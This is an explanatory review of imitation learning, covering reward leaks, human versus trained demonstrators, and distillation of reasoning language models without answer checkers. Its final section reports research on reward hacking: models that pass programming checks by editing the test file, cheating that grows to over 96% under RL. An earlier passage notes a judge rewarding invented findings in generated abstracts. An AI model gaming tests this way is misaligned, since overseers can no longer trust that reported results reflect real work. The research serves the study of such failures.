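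The researchers ran the search on a simplified *Space Invaders* from MinAtar, where they had let episodes end early. The search closed the tuning leak, but the early endings may still have leaked information about the hidden reward. Those endings can't explain the whole result, because the formula also did well on running tasks with fixed-length episodes.

Roboticists have a stronger reason to avoid the true return, because they may have to run a physical robot dozens of times to estimate how often each version succeeds. Many instead compare versions by their error on held-out demonstrations. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) shows that this can rank the versions backwards. A robot can correct some errors but not others, and after a serious one it may never reach the later states in the recording.

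Their method goes through a successful recording and compares the policy's predicted action with the recorded one at each moment. It works out how much error to tolerate from how much the recorded actions vary in similar situations, so the tolerance is wide when the arm moves through open space and narrow when it places an object. An action within the tolerance scores 1, and a larger error scores less. The method then multiplies the scores together as it goes along and averages the running product $C_t$:

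$$C_t = C_{t-1} \times p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the score at step $t$ and $C_0 = 1$. Suppose a recording has five steps and the policy makes one error with a score of 0.5. If it comes at the second step, the running product is 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and the average is 0.6. If it comes at the last step, the average is 0.9. A plain average of the scores would be 0.9 in both cases.

On eight simulated two-armed tasks, the researchers saved 12 versions of each policy during training and ranked them using ten held-out demonstrations. The rank correlation with the real success rate was 0.83 for the new score, 0.52 for the loss used in training and −0.22 for the squared action error. They also ran 1,800 trials on physical robots. For one of the two kinds of policy they tried, training loss and action error ranked the versions roughly backwards, while the new score ranked them well for both kinds.

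Another test shows why average error misleads. The researchers disturbed the same policy either slightly at every step or strongly but only while the robot was aligning the lid of a box. The average error changed by about 2.5% in both cases, but the success rate fell by 4 percentage points in the first and 40 in the second.

The method only ranks policies, so someone still has to test the chosen one on the robot to learn how often it succeeds. In simulation, the average correlation was 0.80 when the method's settings were tuned for each task and 0.69 when all tasks shared one set. The lower figure is the safer guide for a new task, because tuning the settings requires the success rates that the method is meant to make unnecessary.

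### Checks for a reader

A reader can look for both leaks in a paper on imitation learning, usually in the description of the experiments or the appendix.

- **Can episodes end early?** If so, see whether the ending marks success or failure, and whether the authors disclose it.
- **What sign can the imitation reward have?** A reward that is always positive on a task about staying upright, or always negative on a task about finishing quickly, gives the learner a head start.
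- **Is there a run without demonstrations?** A learner with a constant reward is a better baseline than random actions.
- **Can the learner see the score?** It may appear on the screen or among the numbers that describe the state.
- **Who chose the settings, and by what measure?** "Best model" or "oracle selection" usually means the true return. The same question applies to the moment at which training stopped.
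- **How many versions did the authors try for each method?** The best of 100 will tend to beat the best of five even if the two methods are equally good.

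## Trained experts compared with human demonstrators

Even an experiment that closes both leaks can mislead an engineer who wants a robot to learn from people, because its demonstrator is a trained expert rather than a person. One direct way to measure how much this matters is to run the same algorithms on the same task, first with a trained expert's recordings and then with a person's.

### One door, two demonstrators

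In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) compared trained experts with human demonstrators as part of a much larger study. They wrote one program with more than 50 adjustable choices, including the reward formula, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the size of the discriminator, and trained over 500,000 agents with randomly drawn settings. The agents worked on ten tasks, counting each pairing of environment and demonstrator type as one task. Five were the usual running tasks, with experts trained on the coded reward. The other five used the Adroit hand, with trained experts demonstrating pen, door and hammer, and recorded human demonstrations for door and hammer.

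Each learner received 11 demonstrations, thinned to every 20th state-action pair. If a recording lasts 200 steps, that leaves about 110 pairs in all. To judge a choice, the researchers took the 95th percentile of the scores of all agents trained with it. This is roughly the score one could expect from the best of 13 random settings.

Several conclusions depended on whether the demonstrations came from trained experts or humans. AIRL's formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, was the best imitation reward with trained experts, but GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$ did better with human recordings. Giving the discriminator actions as well as states helped on most tasks with trained experts, whereas leaving the actions out worked better with human recordings. With human recordings, there was also more benefit from regularisation (techniques that keep a network from memorising its data), and smaller discriminators that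 learned more slowly worked better.

The result on regularisation is the easiest to explain. A discriminator trained on about 110 human pairs can learn to recognise the demonstrator by an irrelevant habit, such as a slight tremor. It then gives a low score to everything the learner does, even real progress with the door, so the learner gets no useful guidance.

The final scores from the main set of runs, about 25,000 agents per task, show how much harder the human data was to use. Each learner's score is normalised against its own demonstrator's.

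| Task | Demonstrator | Demonstrator's return | Score reached by the top 10% | Top 5% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | trained | 2,882 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| Door | human | 796 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 2.29 |
| Hammer | trained | 12,794 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.37 |
| Hammer | human | 3,071 | 0.46 | 1.15 | 3.04 |

With the trained expert's hammering demonstrations, one agent in ten beat the expert. With the human recordings, the corresponding score was only 0.46. The high human scores in the last column are mostly an effect of the scale. The human return on the hammer task was a quarter of the trained expert's, so a learner with a score of 3.04 had a return of about 9,900, still below the trained expert's 12,794. Selecting these agents required the coded reward, so the tuning leak affects these figures too.

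### How people differ from trained experts

The human returns were low partly because people stop when they are satisfied. The demonstrators decided for themselves when the door was open, and may have stopped slightly short of the position that earns the highest coded reward. Their goal was therefore slightly different from the one the reward encodes. Some of the hammer recordings have such low returns that Orsini and colleagues suspect they are failed attempts.

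The learner's episodes always last exactly 200 steps, while the human recordings vary in length and some are longer. So the learner has to move at a different speed from the person, or spend part of the episode doing something the person never did. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is why the actions were unhelpful. A hand that follows the same path at a different speed passes through similar positions but needs different actions.

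Human demonstrators also pause to think. Suppose one hesitates for nine steps above a block and then grasps it. In that position, 90% of the recorded actions are "do nothing", so a learner that always takes the most common action will hover there forever. The person knew how long the pause had lasted, but the state does not include this. A learner with a memory of its recent steps could copy the pause and then grasp the block.

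Different people may choose different good ways to do a task. If half the demonstrators steer a robot arm one metre to the left of a post and half steer it one metre to the right, a learner that minimises its average squared error will aim for the middle and hit the post. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured how much this kind of averaging reduces success. Their best learner could assign probabilities to several distinct actions. When they made it output a single action instead, its success rate on a two-armed task with six human demonstrators fell by 58% in relative terms.

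A trained expert rarely shows either habit. When the state contains everything relevant, reinforcement learning tends to produce a policy that needs no memory and, apart from any added noise, always takes the same action in the same state.

Some human recordings contain no actions. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for walking and running built partly from motion capture, in which cameras track markers on a person's body. Cameras can record how the joints move but not which muscles produced the movement. A humanoid robot such as Atlas also has different proportions from the person it is supposed to copy. An expert trained in the robot's own simulator avoids both problems, because it controls the robot's body and its actions can be recorded.

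### Bounded and unbounded penalties

Orsini and colleagues suggest that the best reward formula changed because a learner cannot match a person exactly. With a perfect discriminator and episodes of equal length, each formula makes the learner minimise a particular measure of the difference between its own visits and the demonstrator's. Let $\rho_L$ and $\rho_E$ be the shares of time that the learner and the demonstrator spend on each state-action pair. AIRL's formula corresponds to the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

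$$\text{KL}(\rho_L \,\|\, \rho_E) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_L(s,a) \log \frac{\rho_L(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)}$$

and GAIL's to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both with their average $M$:

$$\text{JS}(\rho_L, \rho_E) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\rho_L \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\rho_E \,\|\, M)$$

Suppose the learner opens the door and then spends 20% of its time standing beside it, where the person never stood because the recording had ended. Otherwise it matches the person perfectly. The first measure is infinite because it contains the term $0.2 \log(0.2/0)$. The second is about 0.07 and can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69.

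The rewards differ in the same way. If the discriminator gives a state-action pair a probability of 0.001, AIRL's formula returns −6.9 and GAIL's returns 0.001. AIRL therefore heavily penalises the learner for a situation it may be unable to avoid, while GAIL gives it almost no reward there. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also symmetric, so it penalises a learner equally for adding behaviour and for leaving some out, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises additions much more. Survival bias cannot explain GAIL's advantage here, since all the learner's episodes have the same length.

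This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it separately. Orsini and colleagues had human data for only two tasks and warn that it is hard to generalise from them. The human recordings also differed from the trained ones in several ways at once. Some of the effect might disappear if the learner had a "Done" action, and that part would have little to do with human habits. Even so, the researchers conclude that trained experts are a poor proxy for people, and that testing only on trained experts may favour algorithms that perform badly with human data.

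### Six operators and a robot arm

Mandlekar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the same year with different algorithms. Their study, which became the robomimic benchmark, compared six methods that learn from fixed recordings. In four of the simulated tasks, a single robot arm lifts a cube (Lift), moves a can to another bin (Can), fits a square nut onto a rod (Square), or hangs a tool on a frame it has just assembled (Tool Hang). In the fifth, two arms pass a hammer between them (Transport).

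The demonstrations came from three sources. One experienced person recorded 200 for each task by remote control. Six people of varying skill recorded 50 each for every task except Tool Hang. The researchers also trained an agent by reinforcement learning and recorded versions of it saved throughout its training. They could do this only for Lift and Can, because the algorithm failed to solve the other tasks even after substantial tuning. Benchmarks built on trained experts are therefore biased, because they can include only tasks that reinforcement learning can already solve.

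The table gives success rates for three of the methods. BCQ is an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, so it also uses recorded rewards (here, a reward of 1 for completing the task).

| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | trained agent | 65% | 69% | 75% |
| Can | one skilled person | 95% | 100% | 89% |
| Can | six people | 86% | 100% | 63% |
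| Square | one skilled person | 79% | 84% | 50% |
| Square | six people | 53% | 78% | 14% |
| Transport | one skilled person | 17% | 71% | 7% |
| Transport | six people | 11% | 65% | 3% |

BCQ did best on the trained agent's recordings but came last of the three methods on the human recordings for the same task, although it had rewards to learn from and behavioral cloning did not.

The comparison is confounded because the trained agent's recordings included many poor attempts from early in its training, and BCQ is designed to sort good actions from bad. Mandlekar and colleagues checked this with a dataset in which one person recorded 100 successes and 100 deliberate failures, throwing the can out of the bin in the failures. BCQ should have benefited from the rewards, but it succeeded only 45% of the time, compared with 64% for cloning. Mixed quality alone therefore doesn't explain BCQ's success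 with the trained agent's recordings.

The table also shows that, on Can, memory added about 4 percentage points with demonstrations from the trained agent, 5 with those from the skilled person and 14 with those from the six people. Memory therefore helped about as much with a single practised operator as with a trained agent, and the difficulty came from combining people. The much larger gain on Transport may be due more to the length of the task than to human habits, and there is no trained agent to compare it with.

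All these scores may be somewhat optimistic because of the same tuning leak, since the researchers tested each policy repeatedly during training and reported its best result. When they instead chose the version with the lowest validation loss, or the last version, success fell by 10% to 100% in relative terms.

### Whether rankings carry over

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, provide a much broader test. They trained 162,864 policies on 114 datasets with ten algorithms, some of which imitate and some of which also use recorded rewards. They sorted the 57 datasets with continuous actions by source: 32 came from agents trained by reinforcement learning, eight from scripted controllers, seven from people, six from a mixture of trained agents and planners, and four from cloned policies. They then ranked the algorithms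 separately for each source and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of methods in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. The average over the ten pairs of sources was about 0.17. If there are no ties, two rankings put a given pair of methods in the same order about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. ACT, an action-chunking method, was best on human data, while IQL, an offline reinforcement learning method, had the highest average on data from trained agents but was much less competitive on human data.

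Rankings found on trained experts mostly did not hold on human data, but the source of the data is only part of the reason. When Omi and colleagues sorted the datasets into random groups of the same sizes, the average was only about 0.26, or 63% agreement, because small groups of different tasks produce different rankings regardless of who demonstrates. The gap between 0.17 and 0.26 is a better measure of the source's effect, though a rough one, since there were only seven human datasets. Rankings also transferred poorly between different kinds of machine-generated data, so the problem is not specific to human demonstrators.

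*SynthDemo-RL* (2026) compares synthetic and human demonstrations on the same tasks. The researchers fine-tuned a robot model on each kind, matching the number of episodes, the training budget and the source of the starting positions, and kept only successful synthetic episodes. The model succeeded 56.7% of the time on average with the synthetic data and 97.7% with the human data. The synthetic episodes came from a process guided by a language model, not from experts trained by reinforcement learning, so the figures do not directly measure the gap between trained experts and people. They do show that two sets of successful demonstrations can differ greatly in how useful they are for training. Lack of variety does not obviously explain the difference, because in one group of tasks the synthetic demonstrations varied about as much as the human ones.

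MimicGen, a system described in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), adapts about 200 human demonstrations to new scenes, objects and robot arms, producing more than 50,000 demonstrations of 18 tasks. Policies trained on the generated demonstrations did about as well as policies trained on additional human ones. According to the survey, adapted demonstrations keep human habits as well as skill, whereas a planner moves more smoothly and directly than a person would, and reinforcement learning may find strategies that nobody would demonstrate.

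### Imperfect demonstrators

Gavenski and colleagues say "teacher" rather than "expert", partly because the demonstrator need not know the task well. But plain cloning fits everything in the recordings, including the mistakes. Mandlekar and colleagues divided their six operators into pairs labelled better, okay and worse. On the Square task, plain cloning succeeded 59% of the time with 100 demonstrations from the better pair. Adding 100 from the worse pair lowered this to 47%. The same addition improved cloning with memory from 66% to 73%, perhaps because the policy's recent movements indicate which operator's style it is continuing.

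If somebody can rank the demonstrations, a learner may surpass all of them. Suppose one walk down the corridor takes eight steps, another takes six, and a judge prefers the second. A method can look for a reward that makes this preference likely, using the same formula as for comparisons between attempts. If the learned reward subtracts a fixed amount for each step, the best policy under it is the direct four-step walk, which nobody demonstrated. But the method can extrapolate the wrong trend. If the eight-step walk also bumped into the wall, the method might learn only to avoid walls.

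T-REX is a ranking method of this kind. A related method, D-REX, makes its own ranking by adding increasing noise to a cloned policy and assuming that noisier versions are worse. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) point out in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that these methods need access to the environment, because the learner has to train on the reward it has inferred.

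Beliaev and colleagues' own method, ILEED, needs neither a ranking nor practice. It only needs to know who recorded each demonstration. It assumes that demonstrator $i$ follows a shared good policy $\pi^*$ with probability $\rho_i$ and otherwise picks one of the $|A|$ actions at random:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i\, \pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i}{|A|}$$

ILEED looks for the policy and skill levels that make the recordings most probable. In the full version, a person's skill can also vary from state to state. Suppose one demonstrator in the corridor goes right 95% of the time and another 60%. A policy cloned from equal amounts of data from both would go right 77.5% of the time. ILEED can fit the same data with skill levels of 0.9 and 0.2 and a policy that always goes right, which is better than either demonstrator.

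However, a policy that goes right 95% of the time would fit equally well, with skill levels of 1 and about 0.22, so we can't tell from recordings of a single state which explanation is correct. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the answer is unique only under certain conditions, including that the algorithm is given how the skills needed in different states are related.

ILEED did very well with simulated demonstrators. In a grid world with moving obstacles, where one demonstrator was competent and nine acted almost at random, it earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for cloning. In another test, demonstrators faced three tasks in a row, and each was fully skilled at one task but had only a 10% chance of acting well in the others. ILEED scored 0.80 and the best demonstrator 0.58, because ILEED had combined the demonstrators' strengths. When that chance was 50%, the best demonstrator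 scored slightly higher than ILEED, at 0.90 to 0.86.

The gains were much smaller with human demonstrators. On robomimic's Square task, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average over seven combinations of operators, compared with 61.6% for cloning with memory. With all six operators' data, where estimating skill should be especially useful, both methods succeeded 78.0% of the time. One likely reason is that the simulated demonstrators made exactly the random errors that the formula assumes, and people do not. ILEED's skill estimates were still informative. They rose with the players' ratings, from 0.921 to 0.933, across five rating groups of people playing chess endgames.

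Pan and colleagues tested demonstrators whose errors were less random. The six demonstrators mixed a fully trained agent with an early version of itself, which was poor but acted consistently. On Ant, a four-legged running task, the early version had an average return of 1,266 and the fully trained agent had 6,766. With half the data coming from each, ILEED reached only 1,428 and GAIL 1,387. Pan and colleagues' method reached 6,085, which was more than GAIL achieved with the fully trained agent's half alone (5,660) but did not surpass the best demonstrator.

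That result depended on information a practitioner would not have. The method treats a fixed fraction of the recorded pairs as good, and the researchers set that fraction to its true value. In a test where the true fraction was 10%, the correct setting gave a return of 5,932, while 5% gave 5,888 and 20% gave 1,757, so a practitioner who has to guess is safer guessing low.

| Method | What it needs besides the demonstrations |
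|---|---|
| Cloning | nothing |
| T-REX | a ranking of the demonstrations, and practice |
| D-REX | practice, and a task in which noise makes behaviour worse |
| ILEED | the identity of each demonstrator |
| Pan and colleagues' method | identities, practice, an expert's answer to at least one question, and a cautious guess at the share of good data |

### The case for trained experts

When a new algorithm fails to open a door after learning from human recordings, the algorithm may be at fault. But the recordings may also include failed attempts, the time limit may be unsuitable, or the learner may have opened the door in a way that the person would accept but that earns no credit under the coded reward. A well-trained expert removes most of these possibilities because it has the same body and time limit as the learner and was trained on the reward used to score them both. If the algorithm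 still fails, researchers can look for the fault in the algorithm. Researchers who want to know whether an algorithm can match behaviour at all therefore have good reason to start with a trained expert. Researchers also need artificial demonstrators to check an estimate of skill, as Pan and colleagues did.

An algorithm's advantage over others can depend on who gave the demonstrations. On the Can task, BCQ ranked first of three methods with demonstrations from a trained agent but last with demonstrations from people. Isolating the algorithm from the data is therefore not enough when choosing a method for human data. Such a method has to be tested on human demonstrations, preferably of a similar task performed with the same controls.

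Some researchers now use data from both trained experts and human demonstrators. *SynIL* (2026) tests its method for imperfect demonstrations on D4RL's simulated tasks and on robomimic. Al-Hafez and colleagues' benchmark includes motion capture for all its humanoid environments and expert data recorded in the simulator for most of its environments.

A coded reward can still score the learner when the demonstrators are human. For one walking task, Al-Hafez and colleagues score the learner by comparing the speed of its centre of mass with the demonstrator's. They say that this reward is too simple to train a realistic gait by reinforcement learning, but they found that higher scores went with better imitation. A reward used only to score the learner can be much cruder than one used to train an expert, so benchmarks with human demonstrators can include harder tasks. Mandlekar and colleagues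 could not train an expert for Tool Hang, but cloning with memory, trained on 200 human demonstrations with camera images as input, succeeded 67% of the time.

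## Language models that learn from demonstrations without the answer checker

Researchers run the same experiment on language models, where the coded reward is usually an automatic checker. For a maths problem, the checker compares the model's final answer with a known one, and for a programming problem it runs the code against a set of tests. The expert is a model trained by reinforcement learning to satisfy the checker. It writes solutions, and a second model learns to write similar ones. Practitioners call this distillation, and call the expert the teacher and the second model the student.

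*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup as a Markov decision process. The state is the question plus everything written so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of one). The transition adds that token to the text, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The learner has the expert's solutions but no access to the expert or its reward. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train such a learner, makes each recorded token more probable given the text before it, so it is behavioural cloning.

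### DeepSeek's teacher and its students

The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI published a large example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first model, R1-Zero, learned from a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the training algorithm, GRPO, scored each solution against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

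If four of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format, each correct answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more probable. If all 16 are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that question. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned a model on a few thousand readable solutions, then trained it with rewards from the answer checker and an extra reward for staying in one language. It sampled several solutions per problem from this half-finished model and kept only the correct ones. It also discarded reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 solutions remained, and it added about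 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.

DeepSeek then trained six smaller models on these 800,000 examples by fine-tuning alone. For comparison, it used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model directly on mathematics, code and science problems for over 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved at the first attempt.

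| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1 | 32B student | 32B model trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.8 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3 | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.5 | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9 | 57.2 | 40.2 |

The imitator did better than the model that had the reward, probably because its teacher was so large, at 671 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on a checker can only strengthen solutions that a model sometimes finds by itself, and a large model finds more of them. DeepSeek's early attempts with two much smaller models didn't meaningfully improve their AIME results. The student therefore benefited from discoveries it would probably not have made alone. In the simulated cheetah experiment, by contrast, the expert and learner have the same body and similar networks. Because the student's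 score depends on the teacher's much larger training run, the table also doesn't compare imitation with reinforcement learning at equal compute.

### What the correctness filter adds

By keeping only correct solutions, DeepSeek let the reward back in. Suppose a teacher solves a problem in a fraction $p$ of its attempts. The filter replaces the teacher's policy $\pi$ with

$$\pi(y \mid x, \text{correct}) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}]}{p}$$

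where $x$ is the problem and $y$ a solution. A perfect copy of this new policy would always be right on the problem, even if the teacher is right only half the time. Each solution that survives the filter also carries up to $\log_2(1/p)$ bits from the checker, or one bit when $p$ is a half. A filter applied to 600,000 solutions can therefore be a far larger leak than tuning with the hidden reward.

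In fact, a model that fine-tunes on its own correct solutions is doing a simple form of reinforcement learning. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}]\;\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

which is the standard policy gradient for a reward of 1 or 0. When a teacher writes the solutions, the update has the same form but another model does the exploring. The filter makes sense for a company that has a checker. But the students' scores are weak evidence about legal advice or essays, where nobody can filter the demonstrations this way.

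### Learning to reason from answers alone

Demonstrations of such tasks usually lack the reasoning as well. A published poem doesn't come with the poet's thoughts, and a model fine-tuned on poems learns to write them without planning. Ideally, training would credit every line of reasoning $z$ that makes the expert's answer $a$ to question $q$ likely:

$$\pi(a \mid q) = \sum_z \pi(a, z \mid q)$$

There are far too many possible lines of reasoning to add up all their probabilities, so *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses adversarial imitation instead. In its method, RARO, one language model is both the learner and the critic, which serves as the discriminator.

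1. Draw a batch of questions with expert answers.
2. Have the model write its own reasoning and answer to each question, several times.
3. Give the model, now acting as critic, the question with both answers. It reasons about them and names the expert's answer or declares a tie.
4. Reward the learner with 1 if the critic picked its answer, and the critic with 1 if it picked the expert's. A tie earns each of them a fixed amount between 0 and 1.
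5. Add older pairs of answers to the critic's batch, so that it doesn't forget faults it could once detect.
6. Update the model on both roles with one step of GRPO, and repeat.

The tie option keeps the reward useful as the learner improves. Without it, a critic comparing two equally good answers would have to guess, and the learner's reward would be random. A critic that guesses earns, on average, its probability of being right, so with a tie reward of 0.55, one of the values tested, it should declare a tie unless its chance of being right is above 55%.

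The researchers kept the checker for scoring on two tasks, Countdown (combining four numbers to make 24) and DeepMath (general mathematics problems). The last column below rescales RARO's accuracy so that the starting model gets 0 and the model trained with the checker gets 1.

| Task and model size | Starting model | Fine-tuned | RARO | Trained on the checker | Rescaled RARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
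| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% | 0.94 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% | 0.55 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% | 0.60 |

RARO recovered nearly all of the benefit of having a checker on Countdown, where an answer is easy to verify, but little more than half on DeepMath, where judging an answer often requires solving the problem. On Countdown, the learner began to try combinations, reject them and backtrack, although none of the demonstrations did this. Poetry had no checker, so GPT-5 compared the models' poems with the experts'. It rated the 7B learner's poem higher than the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the fine-tuned model's.

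Cai and colleagues used validation performance to choose which saved version of each model to test. On the two mathematical tasks this presumably required the answer checker, so information from the checker may have affected the scores, though this applies to the competing methods too.

### A separate and larger judge

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, use a separate language model, the judge, as the critic. It can be larger than the learner. The judge reads a question and a single answer, but not the reasoning, and outputs the probability $D$ that the answer came from the reference set. The learner's reward is $D$, or zero if its output has the wrong format. Both models keep training, but the judge skips updates when it becomes too accurate, because the learner has no useful reward signal if the judge rejects all its answers.

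The experiments tested the method on multiplying four-digit numbers, on a programming version of Countdown, and on working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure.

| Task | Fine-tuned | Smaller judge | Larger judge | Trained on the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.5% | 86.1% (0.6B) | 94.9% (4B) | 93.8% |
| Countdown-Code | 44.9% | 71.8% (1.7B) | 87.8% (32B) | 85.8% |
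| Molecular formula | 94.5% | 77.3% (8B) | 81.6% (32B) | 67.9% |

With a large enough judge, the learner matched the checker-trained model on the first two tasks and clearly beat it on the third. This may be because the checker gives every wrong answer the same score, so the model learns nothing from a group of 16 wrong answers. The judge can score a nearly correct formula higher than one that is far off. However, the researchers trained the judge-based learners for longer, and they reported each method's best accuracy on the held-out questions.

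The references for multiplication contain only the product, so the fine-tuned model had to produce it without writing out intermediate steps. This helps explain why fine-tuning scored only 0.5% on that task. On the molecular task, where intermediate steps seem to matter less, fine-tuning beat every other method.

The multiplication test is also somewhat circular. The withheld checker compares an answer with the correct product, which the reference answer already gives, so anyone with the references could rebuild the checker for those questions in one line of code. Countdown is a better test because a problem can have many solutions and the references show only one.

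The researchers also trained a model to write abstracts for medical grant proposals from their titles, a task with no answer checker. People who had or were studying for biomedical doctorates saw a real abstract beside a generated one and mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time, so they did no better than chance. For abstracts by leading commercial models, the figure was 21% to 37%. But the model was given only a title, so any preliminary findings in its abstracts are invented. The judge rewards abstracts for resembling funded proposals, and a convincing false finding increases that resemblance.

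An experiment with general research abstracts shows why the judge has to keep learning. When the researchers used a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, the reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. When the judge trained alongside the learner, the abstracts stayed varied and moved to biomedicine. All the reference abstracts were from that field, although the learner's instructions never mentioned it.

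### How much of the checker remains

Some methods in this family use more of the checker than their descriptions suggest. Wu and colleagues aimed to learn without the expert's reward, but their published algorithm calculates an outcome reward for every solution the learner writes and treats the ones that score zero differently from the rest.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) infers a reward from the expert's written reasoning. A critic learns to separate good solutions from bad ones. The good set contains the expert's solutions and any of the learner's that reach the same answer, and the bad set contains the learner's other solutions and expert solutions with errors inserted. Including both writers in each set stops the critic from simply recognising the expert's style. The paper's description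 of the method as "verifier-free" is generous, because the method compares the learner's answers with the expert's, as a mathematics checker does. The method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, counting the best of three versions each time. After training, using the learned reward to choose among 16 solutions raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) include the checker in the reward. The reward for a bug fix is the discriminator's probability that a human wrote it if the code passes its tests, and 0 if it doesn't. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the fixes stayed as small as human ones, whereas a model trained only on the tests rewrote whole programs. With the discriminator alone, accuracy did not improve. This seems to contradict Bou and colleagues, but the discriminator here was only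 as large as the learner, and Bou and colleagues found that small judges stall on harder tasks. Without running a fix, it is also much harder to tell whether it works than whether it is short.

### Whether fine-tuning generalises worse

The popular slogan that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) memorises while reinforcement learning (RL) generalises comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules or the visual setting. Models trained with RL handled the changes, while those trained with SFT tended to fail. Even so, some SFT beforehand helped RL by stabilising the format of the answers.

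*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), which disputes the slogan, reports that earlier studies also found that fine-tuned models lose more of their old abilities and move further from the original model than models trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model on text it already tends to write, so its other behaviour is less likely to change.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) looks for the cause in the mathematics, by treating fine-tuning as reinforcement learning with an implicit reward. The fine-tuning update for a recorded solution $y^*$ can be written as

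$$\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The fraction acts as the reward. It is zero for every solution except the recorded one, even correct alternatives, and it grows as the recorded solution becomes less probable. The reward is 2 for a recorded solution to which the model gives a probability of 0.5, and 100 for one with a probability of 0.01. Fine-tuning therefore pushes the model hardest towards the recorded solutions it is least likely to write, which could explain both the forgetting and the memorising.

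Critics of the slogan argue that the early comparisons gave fine-tuning poor data or too little training. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues' demonstrations contained no long reasoning, and that a later study with similar results trained only briefly. It adds that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps old abilities, not whether it applies new ones more widely. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* reports that plain fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning when the data are suitable.

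Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, use Qwen models to separate the effects of the quantity and source of fine-tuning data. Reinforcement learning generates many solutions during training, and fine-tuning generalised much better when it had as many correct solutions to learn from. When both methods had the same total budget of attempts, fine-tuning generalised as well as reinforcement learning. A careful mixture of data also worked substantially better than solutions from a single larger model, and with both improvements fine-tuning generalised better than reinforcement learning.

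The slogan therefore seems too broad, and much of the gap it describes comes from the demonstrations. But this doesn't make imitation equally good where no checker exists. Hou and colleagues' result applies to filtered demonstrations, because counting correct solutions requires a checker. Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning can still do very badly, as it did on multiplication. On DeepMath, it left Cai and colleagues' 7B model slightly worse than before.

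### Faults that pass from teacher to student

A correctness filter removes a teacher's failures but not its successful cheating. Suppose a teacher solves 40% of programming problems honestly, passes the tests by a trick on another 10%, and fails the rest. Filtering its demonstrations with the same tests raises the share that use tricks from 10% to 20%.

Damani and colleagues show that a small share of cheating demonstrations can do a lot of damage. In Countdown-Code, a model returns a solution file together with the test file that will check it, and it can cheat by editing the tests. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them contained cheating. A small model fine-tuned on these demonstrations cheated little. When the researchers then trained it on the exploitable checker, it cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.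 The penalty applies token by token, and a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one.

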